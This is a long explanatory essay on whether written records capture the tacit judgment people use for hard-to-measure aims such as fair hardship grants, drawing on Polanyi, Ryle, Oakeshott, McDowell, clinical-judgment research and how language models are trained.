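# Does written text record the tacit judgment people use to pursue aims that are hard to measure?

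## What is being asked, and three ways text can hold judgment

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but have not stated, or cannot state in full. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, who held that we know more than we can tell. It also applies to much work that takes no bodily skill, such as marking essays, chairing a meeting, or deciding which of two needy people should get the money. People who do such work well leave a lot of writing, but they also do a lot that they never write down. Philosophers and social scientists have long asked how much of such people's judgment a reader could recover from the writing alone. The question became practical when engineers began to build systems that learn mainly from text.

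### A committee that must be fair

Suppose a university committee of five meets each month to divide a fund among students in financial trouble, and there is never enough money for everyone. The members have to award the grants fairly, but nobody can tell them, even at the end of the year, whether they did. Fairness is for them a *fuzzy aim*, an aim whose success has no agreed and quick measure. Good stewardship of the fund is another. Spending the whole budget by July is not a fuzzy aim, because anyone can quickly check it against the accounts.

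AI researchers use "fuzzy" in much the same way. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, applies it to tasks that may lack "one crisp, correct answer". *Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats human opinion as one gold standard for grading such tasks. For a piece of software, this means asking the project's maintainers whether they would accept it. The committee has nobody in that position, and the students it turned down would grade it differently than the finance office would.

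It does produce paperwork, starting with published criteria. Real funds differ in how much room their criteria leave. The University of Nottingham makes grants toward the gap between a student's income and essential spending, expects home undergraduates to have taken out their full maintenance loan first, and says it has "very limited discretion" because it follows national guidelines. Birmingham City University (2021) drew up guidelines to make its process "fair and transparent" but may depart from them in exceptional cases. The University of Bath reserves the right to decline any award. LSESU's *Advice Service*, run by the London School of Economics students' union, sets a ceiling for each kind of need, such as £250 for a month's food, and its panel exceeds these ceilings only in exceptional circumstances. Even the strictest of these criteria require some judgment. Someone at Nottingham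 has to decide whether a phone contract is essential, and the LSESU panel has to recognise an exceptional case.

After each meeting the secretary writes minutes, with names, sums and perhaps a line of reasons, and each applicant gets a letter.

The committee never writes down the rest. One member telephones a student's personal tutor before the meeting. Another has seen so many laptops reported broken in the last week of term that she silently discounts the claim, and her colleagues do the same. The committee then makes an exception to its rule for a student who turned down the maintenance loan because her religion forbids paying interest. They discuss her case for ten minutes but record only "Approved, £400".

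Published policies refer to this layer only indirectly. University Centre Sparsholt's *Hardship Funding Policy* promises an assessment that considers "individual circumstances known to the panel", which is broad enough to cover things applicants were not asked about on any form. St Mary's University tells students that a member of its funding staff will discuss the details of an award in person, and that conversation may leave no written record.

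### Statement, trace and gap

The committee's criteria are a *stated record*, meaning text in which people say how or why they do something. Other examples are rules, manuals, the reasons in a refusal letter, and the memoirs of a retired chair.

A *trace* is text that the practice leaves behind, from which a reader may infer a pattern that nobody stated. Someone who compared three years of application forms with the sums awarded might find that students with children get close to the maximum, while students who ask for round numbers get about half of what they request. Neither pattern appears in the criteria, and the members might sincerely deny the second.

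*Unrecorded practice* is whatever shapes decisions but leaves neither a stated record nor a trace. For example, two students send in nearly identical forms, and one gets £600 while the other gets nothing because of a call to a tutor. The archive holds both forms and both outcomes but no sign of the call, so the difference in outcomes looks like chance.

Which side of this line a habit falls on depends on how regular it is. If members telephone only when a student's statement names a tutor, and the call usually helps, then statements that name a tutor will go with larger awards. The calls then leave a trace in the archive, but a misleading one, because a reader could easily conclude that the committee rewards students simply for naming a tutor.

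### Nobody bothered, somebody preferred not to, nobody could

A committee can be silent about its methods for quite different reasons, and the reason matters for what more writing could supply.

Often *nobody bothered to say it*. All five members read the bank statements before the personal statement and know that the others do too, so it never comes up. The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing among experimental physicists. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he calls it mismatched salience. A difficult experiment has endless variables that might matter, the scientist who can do it does not realize what the newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins classes as "relational" the things people could describe in principle if someone made the effort.

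Sometimes people *prefer not to* write down how they made a judgment. If a hardship committee published its doubts about claims for broken laptops, applicants would soon claim for broken boilers instead. If the chair recorded in the minutes that the committee had bent its loan rule, someone would cite the exception the next year. Appeals also discourage explanation. Regent College London's *Hardship Fund* lets a rejected student appeal on two grounds, that the panel did not follow the procedure or that there is new evidence which the student had a valid reason for not providing earlier. Under rules like these, a careful secretary has good reason to write letters showing that the panel followed the procedure, and little reason to explain how its members weighed one student against another. Collins notes that scientists also guard tricks of the trade, and that journal articles conventionally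 present research as effortless, so an author who described the difficulties would look weak.

Sometimes *nobody could* write the judgment down. The committee members agree within seconds that a statement sounds untrue, but none of them can point to the sentence that made them doubt it. Collins distinguishes several conditions that an outsider would treat as one. Some knowledge can be passed on only by showing, pointing or feeling. Physicists have no exact language for how much care a step needs, and the committee has none for how much doubt a story deserves. People also have habits that they don't know are important, so a visitor picks them up without either person noticing. The deepest cases are abilities like speaking one's native language, where people produce acceptable sentences without knowing how they do it.

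People disagree about whether that last group will ever be put into words. Reductionists, as Collins describes them, expect science to explain every such ability in terms of the body and brain, while others hold that a skill like language is a social accomplishment that can't be explained by describing the brain. Collins sets this dispute aside, and this report does too, because saying that nobody could explain an ability nearly always means that nobody could explain it yet. A member who can't say why a statement sounds false to her might be able to after someone shows her fifty statements she rejected.

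Collins's definition of tacit knowledge covers all these cases, because it includes what scientists can pass on by personal contact but *have not* or *cannot* set out in words, formulas or diagrams. He finds deliberate concealment the least philosophically interesting case. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, examines secrets and related cases more closely because they show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit can be. Lynch's emphasis seems better for a question about text, because a reader of the archive misses a rule the committee hid just as completely as one it could not have put into words.

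The difference starts to matter when the archive grows from one committee's files to the writing of thousands. If nobody at one university bothered to write something down, somebody at another may have put it in a handbook for new members, and one handbook is enough to record it. Judgment that people had a motive to keep quiet about is less likely to turn up, because most committees share the motive, although a retired member with nothing to lose may still write a frank memoir. Judgment that nobody could put into words won't be stated in any handbook or memoir, so the text can hold it only as a trace, if at all.

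### When the text is the act

Some texts carry out an action instead of describing one. The committee makes an award by sending the award letter, a judge's ruling decides the case, and a programmer's code does the job it was written for. When a tutor helps a student over a chat window, the chat is the teaching, and it includes every hint and the point at which the tutor held back the answer and asked another question. A tutor's memoir about patience is a very different sort of text, even if it is the same length, because it describes teaching that happened elsewhere.

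So the contrast between text and action is too crude, because text can describe a practice, be part of it, or do both. In a refusal letter, the refusal is an act, while the reasons below it are a stated record, which the author wrote with a possible appeal in mind. The students' own writing is mixed in a similar way. Falmouth University suggests points for applicants to address in a supporting statement, and reminds them to make clear which of their problems were "reasonably unforeseeable". A statement that follows this guidance contains information about both the student's life and the panel's criteria, which the student has just read.

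Even where the text is the act, relevant things may happen outside it. At the LSE, an adviser from the students' union presents each case to the panel, and the union urges students to tell the adviser their full circumstances. A file containing the form and the decision may lack what the adviser added. Much less is missing from a text chat between a student and a remote tutor, provided they never spoke.

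### What a language model learns from

The answer matters for AI because some developers now want their systems to exercise judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its language model to behave, generally favors cultivating judgment over strict rules, and compares this with the trust people place in experienced senior professionals. A system that learns from human writing could pick up the know-how behind such judgment if the writing contains it. Otherwise, developers lose one defense against the drift toward whatever is easy to measure, which Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019).

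A language model is a computer program that developers train to predict the next piece of text. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually begin with random parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the program, and feed in very large bodies of text, a stage called pretraining. At each point the program gives a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and nobody supplies a definition of fairness at any stage.

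Such a program could still learn something from a committee's files. Where an application comes just before the committee's reply, the program will predict "approved" or "declined" more accurately the more it has learned about how committees decide. This makes traces useful in a way the stated record is not. But Sparsholt and LSESU both promise students confidentiality, so the forms and letters are kept private, while the criteria are on public websites. A model trained mostly on web text has probably had many sets of criteria to learn from but very few decisions.

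Pretraining yields what engineers call a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not yet suited to most practical uses. Most developers therefore train it further, in what they call post-training. One standard method works with human ratings, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks it into three steps:

- Developers train the base model on examples of good answers to instructions.
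- The model produces several answers to the same request, people rank or compare them, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer.
- Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it from straying too far from where it started.

Developers of commercial systems repeat this loop many times, sometimes using another language model to make the comparisons. They can also reward answers that pass a check for correctness, a method that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method works for mathematics and computer code but not for hardship grants, which have no such check.

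The text stage of training is also less simple than it once was. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, drawn heavily from the web. The developers added agentic data, meaning material about carrying out tasks in many steps, as soon as they began to lengthen the stretch of text the model can handle at once, well before post-training.

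These further stages of training make any test of the main question harder to interpret. If a finished model handles a hardship case well, its judgment may come from human writing, from raters who liked one answer better than another, or from practice on tasks with checkable answers. If it handles the case badly, the text may lack the know-how, or post-training may have hidden it by teaching the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer. The later stages can change a model substantially. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites work in which people preferred models with this extra training to much larger base models at following instructions. A tester can try to separate the influences by giving the same case to the base model. But a base model only continues text, so the tester has to present the case as a document, such as a set of minutes that breaks off before the decision. A poor continuation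 may mean only that the minutes were unconvincing.

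## Philosophers argue that judgment outruns its rules, 1945 to 1979

Between 1945 and 1979, four philosophers argued that rules could not capture the judgment of the people who follow them. Gilbert Ryle wrote about the mind, Michael Oakeshott about politics, Michael Polanyi about science, and John McDowell about virtue. Their arguments do not establish that no writing could capture such judgment, because they mainly concern explicit statements, such as rules, and a written record such as a committee's archive also contains decisions.

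### Ryle's regress

Ryle attacked a view he called intellectualism. An intellectualist thinks that acting intelligently means doing two things, first considering a rule or some other truth about how to act, and then acting on it. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, replies that if this were so, nobody could ever act intelligently. His argument has four steps:

1. Suppose an act is intelligent only because the person first considered, intelligently, some proposition about how to do it.
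2. Considering a proposition is also something people do, and they can do it well or stupidly. Someone might call to mind a maxim that has no bearing on the case.
3. So the considering is intelligent only because of an earlier act of considering, which needs another one before it, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can get through an endless series of acts before starting, so nobody ever acts intelligently. But people plainly do, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

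Ryle compared this to a world where nobody has money, so nobody can get a loan. He repeated the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

Ryle also ran the regress in the other direction, from the rule to the act. A person with the right rule in mind still has to apply it. Ryle borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll in which a pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher offers him an extra statement, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it and recites it, but still doesn't see. More statements of the same kind won't help him, because he lacks the ability to infer one statement from others.

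A hardship committee would face this second regress if its members wrote guidance on what counts as an exceptional case, because someone would then have to apply the guidance.

In Ryle's best-known illustration, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them by heart but may still play badly.

Ryle still thinks know-how can be described, and that one can always explain, in principle if not in practice, why a skilled person tends to succeed. Aristotle extracted rules of inference from people who already argued well, and Mrs Beeton's recipes describe what good cooks already did. Ryle says such rules belong to "manuals for novices", but the rules can't give a novice the ability to apply them.

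Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, restates the regress with assembly instructions, which help only a reader who knows what a screwdriver is and how to use one. Hertzberg concludes that people must be able to exercise *some* skills without instructions, but this doesn't show that the same is true of most skills. The regress would be just as valid if the only thing a hardship panel left unwritten were the ability to read English and add up rent.

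Nyíri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, raises a different doubt, that the regress "somehow loses its magic" once one considers machines that apply rules. By the 1980s computer programs were already doing parts of medical diagnosis, and they applied rules to cases without any upbringing or social life. Ryle could accept the example, since a machine applies a rule because it was built to, without consulting another rule. Still, the example shows that whatever stops the regress need not be unique to people.

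### Know-how as a kind of fact

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson made the most influential reply to Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001). They argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case, so they first have to answer Ryle's regress argument, which they say has two premises. The first is that anyone who does something uses knowledge of how to do it. The second is that anyone who uses knowledge of a fact contemplates the proposition that states it.

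The first premise is plausible only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how. The regress therefore continues only if contemplating a proposition is also an intentional action. But on that reading the second premise is false, because people use what they know all the time without deliberately contemplating it, as when they turn a doorknob to open a door. If "contemplating" instead covers something that happens without any intention, the second premise may be true, but the first no longer applies to contemplating, which therefore needs no know-how. Stanley and Williamson conclude that no consistent reading of the two premises produces a regress.

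Stanley and Williamson base their own account on grammar. "She knows how to ride a bicycle" resembles "she knows where to park", which means that she knows an answer to a question. On their account, she knows how to ride if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. But she could know that without knowing how to ride, since she could point at a passing cyclist and say truly that *that* is a way for her to ride. They therefore add that she must think of the way under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly as something to do rather than watch.

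Some of Ryle's readers think this debate misses his point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that he denied that intelligence requires acts of grasping truths. On this reading, later writers who debate mental states that represent propositions have assumed something Ryle never granted.

Whether Ryle or Stanley is right hardly matters to the question about text. According to a discussion on the website Minds Online, both hold that people exercise know-how directly, without stopping to contemplate anything. The chess opponent still loses under either theory. Suppose a committee member's skill consists in knowing that *this* is how to spot an invented story, where "this" is something she does and can't describe. She then knows a fact, but that doesn't make her skill any easier to put in a handbook.

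### Oakeshott's cookery book

In his essay *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), the English political philosopher Oakeshott divided the knowledge in any activity into two kinds. *Technical knowledge* consists of rules that a person can learn by heart from a book, such as the Highway Code or a set of recipes. *Practical knowledge* exists only in use, and nobody can formulate it as rules. He argued that every activity needs both, so someone who has only the cookery book can't cook. He was criticizing the Rationalist, who believes that all knowledge is technical and therefore expects to learn politics from a doctrine.

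He thought a novice could acquire practical knowledge only through continuous contact with someone who practises the activity. In a footnote he retells an old Chinese story about a wheelwright who finds a duke reading the sages and tells him that their words are the dregs of dead men. The wheelwright explains that he can't put his own feel for the right stroke of the chisel into words, or pass it on even to his son.

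The story extends Oakeshott's complaint from rules to books in general, but its example is weak support because a book about making wheels contains no wheels and can only record what someone can state about the craft. Oakeshott's distinction doesn't settle what a patient reader could learn from a volume of a judge's rulings, which are the judge's actual work.

### Polanyi on clues, maxims and masters

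Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, went further than Ryle or Oakeshott in explaining why skilled people can't describe what they do. He distinguished two kinds of awareness. Someone hammering a nail has *focal* awareness of the nail. She has only *subsidiary* awareness of the handle pressing on her palm, because she relies on that feeling to attend to the nail. People recognise a face in the same way, by relying on features they couldn't list.

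The two kinds of awareness interfere with each other. A pianist who starts watching her fingers is likely to stumble. Polanyi allows that studying the separate motions of a skill can help in training, but he thinks a performer who attended only to those motions would be unable to perform. His account fits the committee member who finds a statement unconvincing. She has been using the details to make sense of the student's story. If a colleague asks which detail bothered her, she has to focus on the details, and they stop working as clues to the story.

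Polanyi thought science depended on this sort of judgment. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he argues that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea, and that no firm rules decide whether a proposed solution holds. The economist David Autor later coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell.

Polanyi thought stated rules had some use, but in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he calls many of them *maxims*, meaning rules that only people who already have the skill can apply properly. Jacobs quotes his political example in *Tradition in a Free Society*. British public life in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries developed an art of exercising liberty, along with doctrines that were maxims of that art. The French revolutionaries took over the doctrines without the art, and Polanyi thinks the doctrines were meaningless to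 people who didn't know how to apply them.

If he is right, how much a text conveys depends on who reads it. "Be careful with round numbers" might remind an experienced panel member of a dozen awkward cases, while a new member would just start rejecting round numbers. Lowney, who applies Polanyi's theory to ethics, similarly treats the moral law as a procedure for the student to follow but, for the moral virtuoso, an incomplete expression of a way of being that stays tacit.

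Polanyi therefore thought that novices need masters. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi’s Terminology* quotes his claim that an apprentice who watches and copies a master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including some the master doesn't explicitly know. The apprentice has to trust the master before seeing why the master's way works, which Polanyi describes as submitting to authority. Jacobs explains that Polanyi thought parents, teachers and clergy pass liberty on to the young in the same way.

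The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper was less deferential to tradition. Jacobs reports that Oakeshott's 1947 essay helped prompt Popper to develop a theory that people can criticise and improve their traditions much as scientists improve theories. Polanyi would reply that people can't examine their standards while they are using them.

Nyíri has a simpler objection to the apprenticeship story. He learned to ride a bicycle without a master, by falling off. Physicists can write down how a cyclist keeps balance, but the formula wouldn't help anyone ride. He suggests that technical skills like cycling don't depend on a tradition the way social skills like speaking do. Collins later made a finer version of this distinction. Sharing out a fund fairly is presumably a social skill.

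### McDowell on virtue

McDowell's essay *Virtue and Reason* (1979) begins with a reliably kind person. She notices what a situation requires of her, and McDowell counts this sensitivity as a form of knowledge. He denies that her consistency must come from a principle, even an unstated one. He follows Aristotle, who held that generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. McDowell argues that however subtle a code of conduct was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike its own author as wrong. This could happen without the author changing her mind, because the code had never captured what she thought.

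McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to answer the objection that the code was just too short. A teacher trains a pupil to add two, and the pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing in the examples he has seen rules this out. Most people write 1002 because they share a sense of what counts as the same, and McDowell thinks this agreement rests on shared human responses and interests, with no deeper guarantee. If even arithmetic depends on such responses, then the fact that kindness also depends on them is no objection to it.

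This half of McDowell's argument removes a reason for believing that a hidden principle must exist, but it can't show that virtue has no code. Arithmetic does have a code in the ordinary sense, and a pocket calculator can keep adding two. The case against a code for virtue therefore rests on the other half of the argument, which is that people draw up codes and find that they go wrong. That experience is good evidence about the codes people have written, but weaker evidence about every possible code.

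### From rules to cases

Even if no list of rules could make a novice judge well, a collection of cases might, and some of the people who argued that rules were not enough recommended cases as the remedy. Kant noticed in the eighteenth century that rules for applying rules would themselves need applying. Nyíri quotes his remark that a physician, judge or ruler may know excellent rules, even well enough to teach them, and still stumble in using them. Kant thought nothing could cure a lack of natural judgment. But he also allowed that people might stumble because they had too little training through examples and practice, and he called the sharpening of judgment the "one great benefit of examples".

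Polanyi makes the same point with his own medical example. A doctor who can't recognise an accentuated second sound of the pulmonary artery gains nothing by reading about the diseases in which it occurs. He learns to recognise it by listening to patients in whom an expert knows the sound is present, and to others in whom it is absent, until he can tell them apart. He is learning from labelled cases that he can hear. Written cases would teach him the same skill only where the writing contains whatever the expert responds to.

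The first claim would lead to the second, at least for machines, if it meant that no finite specification of any kind could capture fairness. A computer that learned from cases would end up with a finite program, which is in a sense a very long list of instructions, so no number of cases could then teach it fairness. But none of the four philosophers shows that fairness is beyond every finite specification. Ryle and Oakeshott mean rules that a person reads and then applies, Polanyi means rules that practitioners can state, and McDowell means codes that people draw up and find inadequate. A program made up of millions of numbers that nobody can read is not a rule in any of these senses.

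Ryle discusses a chess player who passes on maxims, but he doesn't consider one who passes on ten thousand recorded games. He says people acquire a skill by doing exercises that a teacher corrects, inspired by examples and precepts. An archive has plenty of examples but doesn't correct the reader's attempts, so there is a reason to want more than an archive. But Ryle is describing good teaching, and he never argues that nobody could learn another way. Oakeshott asserts that a novice needs contact with a practitioner, but he too gives no argument that a novice couldn't learn from recorded cases.

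Polanyi comes close to arguing the opposite. In *Personal Knowledge* he uses the common law to illustrate how a tradition works. Courts follow earlier decisions because they take the law to be embodied in them, and the decision itself binds later courts, whatever the judge remarked about it in passing. A judge can therefore misdescribe his own ruling. Polanyi concludes that practical wisdom lies more truly in what people do than in the rules they state for doing it. In this report's terms, he trusts the trace over the stated record, and the same law reports contain both.

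*Analogy Reversed*, an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal* (2021) that builds on Polanyi's account of the common law, argues that a past case never fixes how a later judge must use it. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), the court released the parties from a contract to hire a music hall that had burned down. Eleven years later, judges disagreed about whether *Taylor* applied to a charter for San Francisco that was delayed by more than half a year after the ship ran aground. Baron Bramwell, for the majority, held that it did because he took *Taylor* to be about contracts that had lost their purpose. Baron Cleasby dissented, taking it to be about the destruction of the thing hired. American law later extended this line of cases to deals that had become commercially impracticable, but English courts refused to do so. *Analogy Reversed* argues that the legal community is the real constraint on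 judges, because they anticipate what their colleagues will accept and then look for precedents to justify it.

This problem is serious for anyone who has read only *Taylor*, but less so for someone who has also read the later English decisions, because each one shows how English judges framed the earlier rulings and how far they extended them. The article is about what a precedent obliges a judge to decide, but someone who only wants to predict the decision can learn from the court's habits, even if those habits aren't binding.

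Polanyi gives a separate reason to think that cases fall short. An apprentice picks up things that neither he nor his master notices, so the finished work may not preserve them. Polanyi's example is Stradivari, whose violins survive but, he thought, had still not been equalled by people with microscopes, chemistry and electronics. If he was right, the art was lost even though its traces were complete. But when Fritz and colleagues (2012), in *Player preferences among new and old violins*, had violinists try old and new instruments without knowing which was which, the favourite was new and the least popular was a Stradivari. So it is less clear than Polanyi thought that anything was lost.

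The violin is also an unusually uninformative trace, since it contains no record of the wood its maker rejected. Nyíri puts the general thesis more carefully. In what he calls *primary traditions*, the knowledge can't be separated from the way people hand it down, and it is lost when the tradition ends. He believes such traditions exist, but he adds that someone might still separate the knowledge in a context different in kind from the original, and he leaves open what that context might be.

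McDowell's reason concerns the learner, so it would apply even to a complete archive. To see which cases are alike, a learner has to care about what is at stake in them. Two students report the same income and rent, but one asks for very little because she is ashamed to ask. A reader who isn't moved by her shame will treat the two files as alike. Aristotle addressed his lectures on ethics to people who had already been well brought up, and McDowell argues in *Mind and World* (1994) that upbringing gives a child a "second nature". On this view, learners have to care before they study the cases, or they will draw the wrong lesson from them.

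McDowell doesn't rule out that a learner without the concern could sort the cases correctly. With enough files, it might find that a small request combined with a certain tone goes with a larger award, and it could then match the committee without caring about anyone. It is much harder to know in advance whether it would still match the committee on a kind of case that none of the files contained. Wittgenstein's pupil wrote every number correctly up to 1000 and only then went wrong.

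## Experts' explanations compared with their decisions, 1954 to 1985

While philosophers argued about whether rules could capture judgment, psychologists looked for rules in people's decisions. They studied experts who judged many similar cases, such as clinicians diagnosing patients, and worked out from the decisions alone how much weight each piece of information seemed to have. They could then check the resulting rule against the patients' actual diagnoses and against what the experts said about how they decided.

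Research comparing experts' explanations with their decisions grew out of a dispute over how good the experts' judgments were. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas generally did at least as well. Twenty-five years later, Dawes (1979) reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that he could find no study in which clinicians beat a formula that used the same information. But those formulas were fitted to past outcomes, so psychologists could not learn from them how clinicians think. To study that, they had to fit formulas to the clinicians' own judgments.

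### An equation for one expert

Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, had suggested the method in 1923 as a way to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. An invented example shows how it works. An admissions reader at a college rates each applicant from 0 to 100 according to how well she expects the student to do. Each file contains three *cues*, meaning pieces of information that bear on the verdict: a test score, school grades and a reference, all scored from 0 to 10. A psychologist collects a few hundred of her past ratings and looks for the weights that come closest to reproducing them, using a standard technique called linear regression. The equation has this form, where each *x* is a cue and each *b* is a number to be found:

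rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

With made-up weights, it might come out as:

rating = 10 + 4 × test + 3 × grades + 1 × reference

An applicant who scores 8, 6 and 5 gets 10 + 32 + 18 + 5, which is 65. The reader may never have thought of the test as four times as important as the reference, and she might deny it if someone told her.

Suppose two applicants both score 8, 6 and 5. The reader rated one 72 first thing in the morning and the other 58 last thing at night. The equation gives both of them 65. If the gap between her ratings is due only to tiredness, the equation will on average be more accurate than she was. A copy of an expert can therefore outperform the expert, because it applies her usual weights consistently.

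But perhaps she wasn't tired, and the second reference mentioned that the student had stopped attending classes, in a phrase that didn't affect its score. In that case, the 58 reflected good judgment that the equation left out. Psychologists couldn't tell from her ratings which of these happened, so they had to check the outcomes.

### Twenty-nine clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, made this check with verdicts that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores. If so, a simple weighted sum of the scores should have been a poor substitute for the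 clinicians' judgment.

The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of .28 with the true diagnoses, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The equations fitted to their ratings averaged .31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the clinician whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg built each equation from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the equation was still more accurate than the clinician in 72% of comparisons.

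Goldberg used a formula that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the true outcome.
- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's verdicts.
- G is how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with the best one.
- C is how far the judge's departures from her weighted sum match the part of the outcome that the best weighted sum misses.

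The fitted equation is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is just G × Rₑ. For the average clinician, G was .68, Rₑ was .46, Rₛ was .77 and C was .08. The equation therefore scores .68 × .46, or .31. The first part of the clinician's score is .31 × .77, or .24, and the second part adds about .05. The total is .29 instead of the clinicians' actual average of .28 because averages over 29 people don't multiply exactly. So clinicians lost about .07 by departing from their own weighted sums, and regained about .05 because some of the departures were right. They seem to have seen something in the profiles that the equation missed, but they were too inconsistent to score higher than it did.

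The average of all 29 verdicts on each patient scored .35, better than the typical equation. An equation fitted to that average did no better, because averaging had already removed most of the individual inconsistency. A committee that pools independent opinions may get the same benefit without any statistics.

### An admissions committee, and weights drawn at random

Dawes (1971), in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, applied the method to his own psychology department at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the department's staff rated 111 graduate students on a scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". These ratings had a correlation of .19 with the admissions committee's judgments of the students when it admitted them. An equation fitted to the committee's judgments, using standard aptitude test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's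 college, predicted the staff's ratings better, with a correlation of .25.

The committee believed it was also weighing other things in the files. Dawes concluded that it didn't know what these were, "except perhaps on a vague verbal level", and that trying to assess them made its judgments worse. His evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. He could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the .19, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. With so few students, the true figure could easily have been .4 or zero. All of them had been admitted, so the comparison leaves out any skill the committee had in rejecting applicants.

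A later test made it less clear that the equations had extracted the experts' hidden policy. For each of five data sets, Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, replaced the fitted weights with random ones 10,000 times. They kept only the direction of each cue, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. Dawes reports that the random weights did about as well on average as weights fitted to the experts. For the Oregon students, the random weights averaged .39, the fitted equation scored .25, and equal weights scored .48.

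This happens because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank people in much the same order. Even when two cues are unrelated, a sum that counts the first double has a correlation of .80 with a sum that counts the second double. So when a fitted equation beats an expert, it shows mainly that the expert was looking at relevant cues and knew whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, not that the expert's particular weights were well chosen.

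The equation also needn't describe how the expert thinks. In one experiment, people learned to value ellipses by size, shape and greyness, according to a rule that multiplied the cues together. A weighted sum fitted to their estimates was still more accurate than the estimates themselves, .89 to .84. But such an equation does predict the expert well. Goldberg reports that for many kinds of clinical decision, a weighted sum predicts a judge's verdicts about as well as the judge's own consistency allows. That is useful to someone who wants to know what a committee will do next, even if the committee reaches its decisions quite differently.

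Experts were still needed to decide what to look at, which the statistics could not do. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the coded features did predict survival. The doctors' skill was in seeing the features, and the equation could use that skill only because the doctors had to write the features down for the study.

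### Asking people for their reasons

None of these equations required the experts to explain their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested whether people's explanations could be trusted. They usually varied one detail of a situation between groups, measured whether it changed people's responses, and then asked the people what had influenced them.

In one study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words raised the rate of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned the pairs when asked to explain their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

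The best-known study came about by accident. In a shop, the researchers asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved they were, but 86% of those who read it said it had added to the passage's emotional effect.

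Nisbett and Wilson thought people were answering from general beliefs about what causes what. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee at the interview, or had been in a car accident, and whether the women expected to meet the applicant. The women judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected their judgment. Other people, who had never seen the application, guessed how such details would affect a judgment.

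| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports against actual effects | Readers' reports against outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| How much they liked her | −.31 | .89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades count, and no better than chance on the rest. But in every row they agreed closely with people who hadn't read the application. If this is typical, stated reasons are weak evidence of how people decide. Someone might sincerely explain a decision in a memoir or a letter of reasons and still write little that a stranger couldn't have made up. Many such explanations would agree with one another because the people writing them share a culture, and someone studying them could mistake the agreement for evidence that they are accurate.

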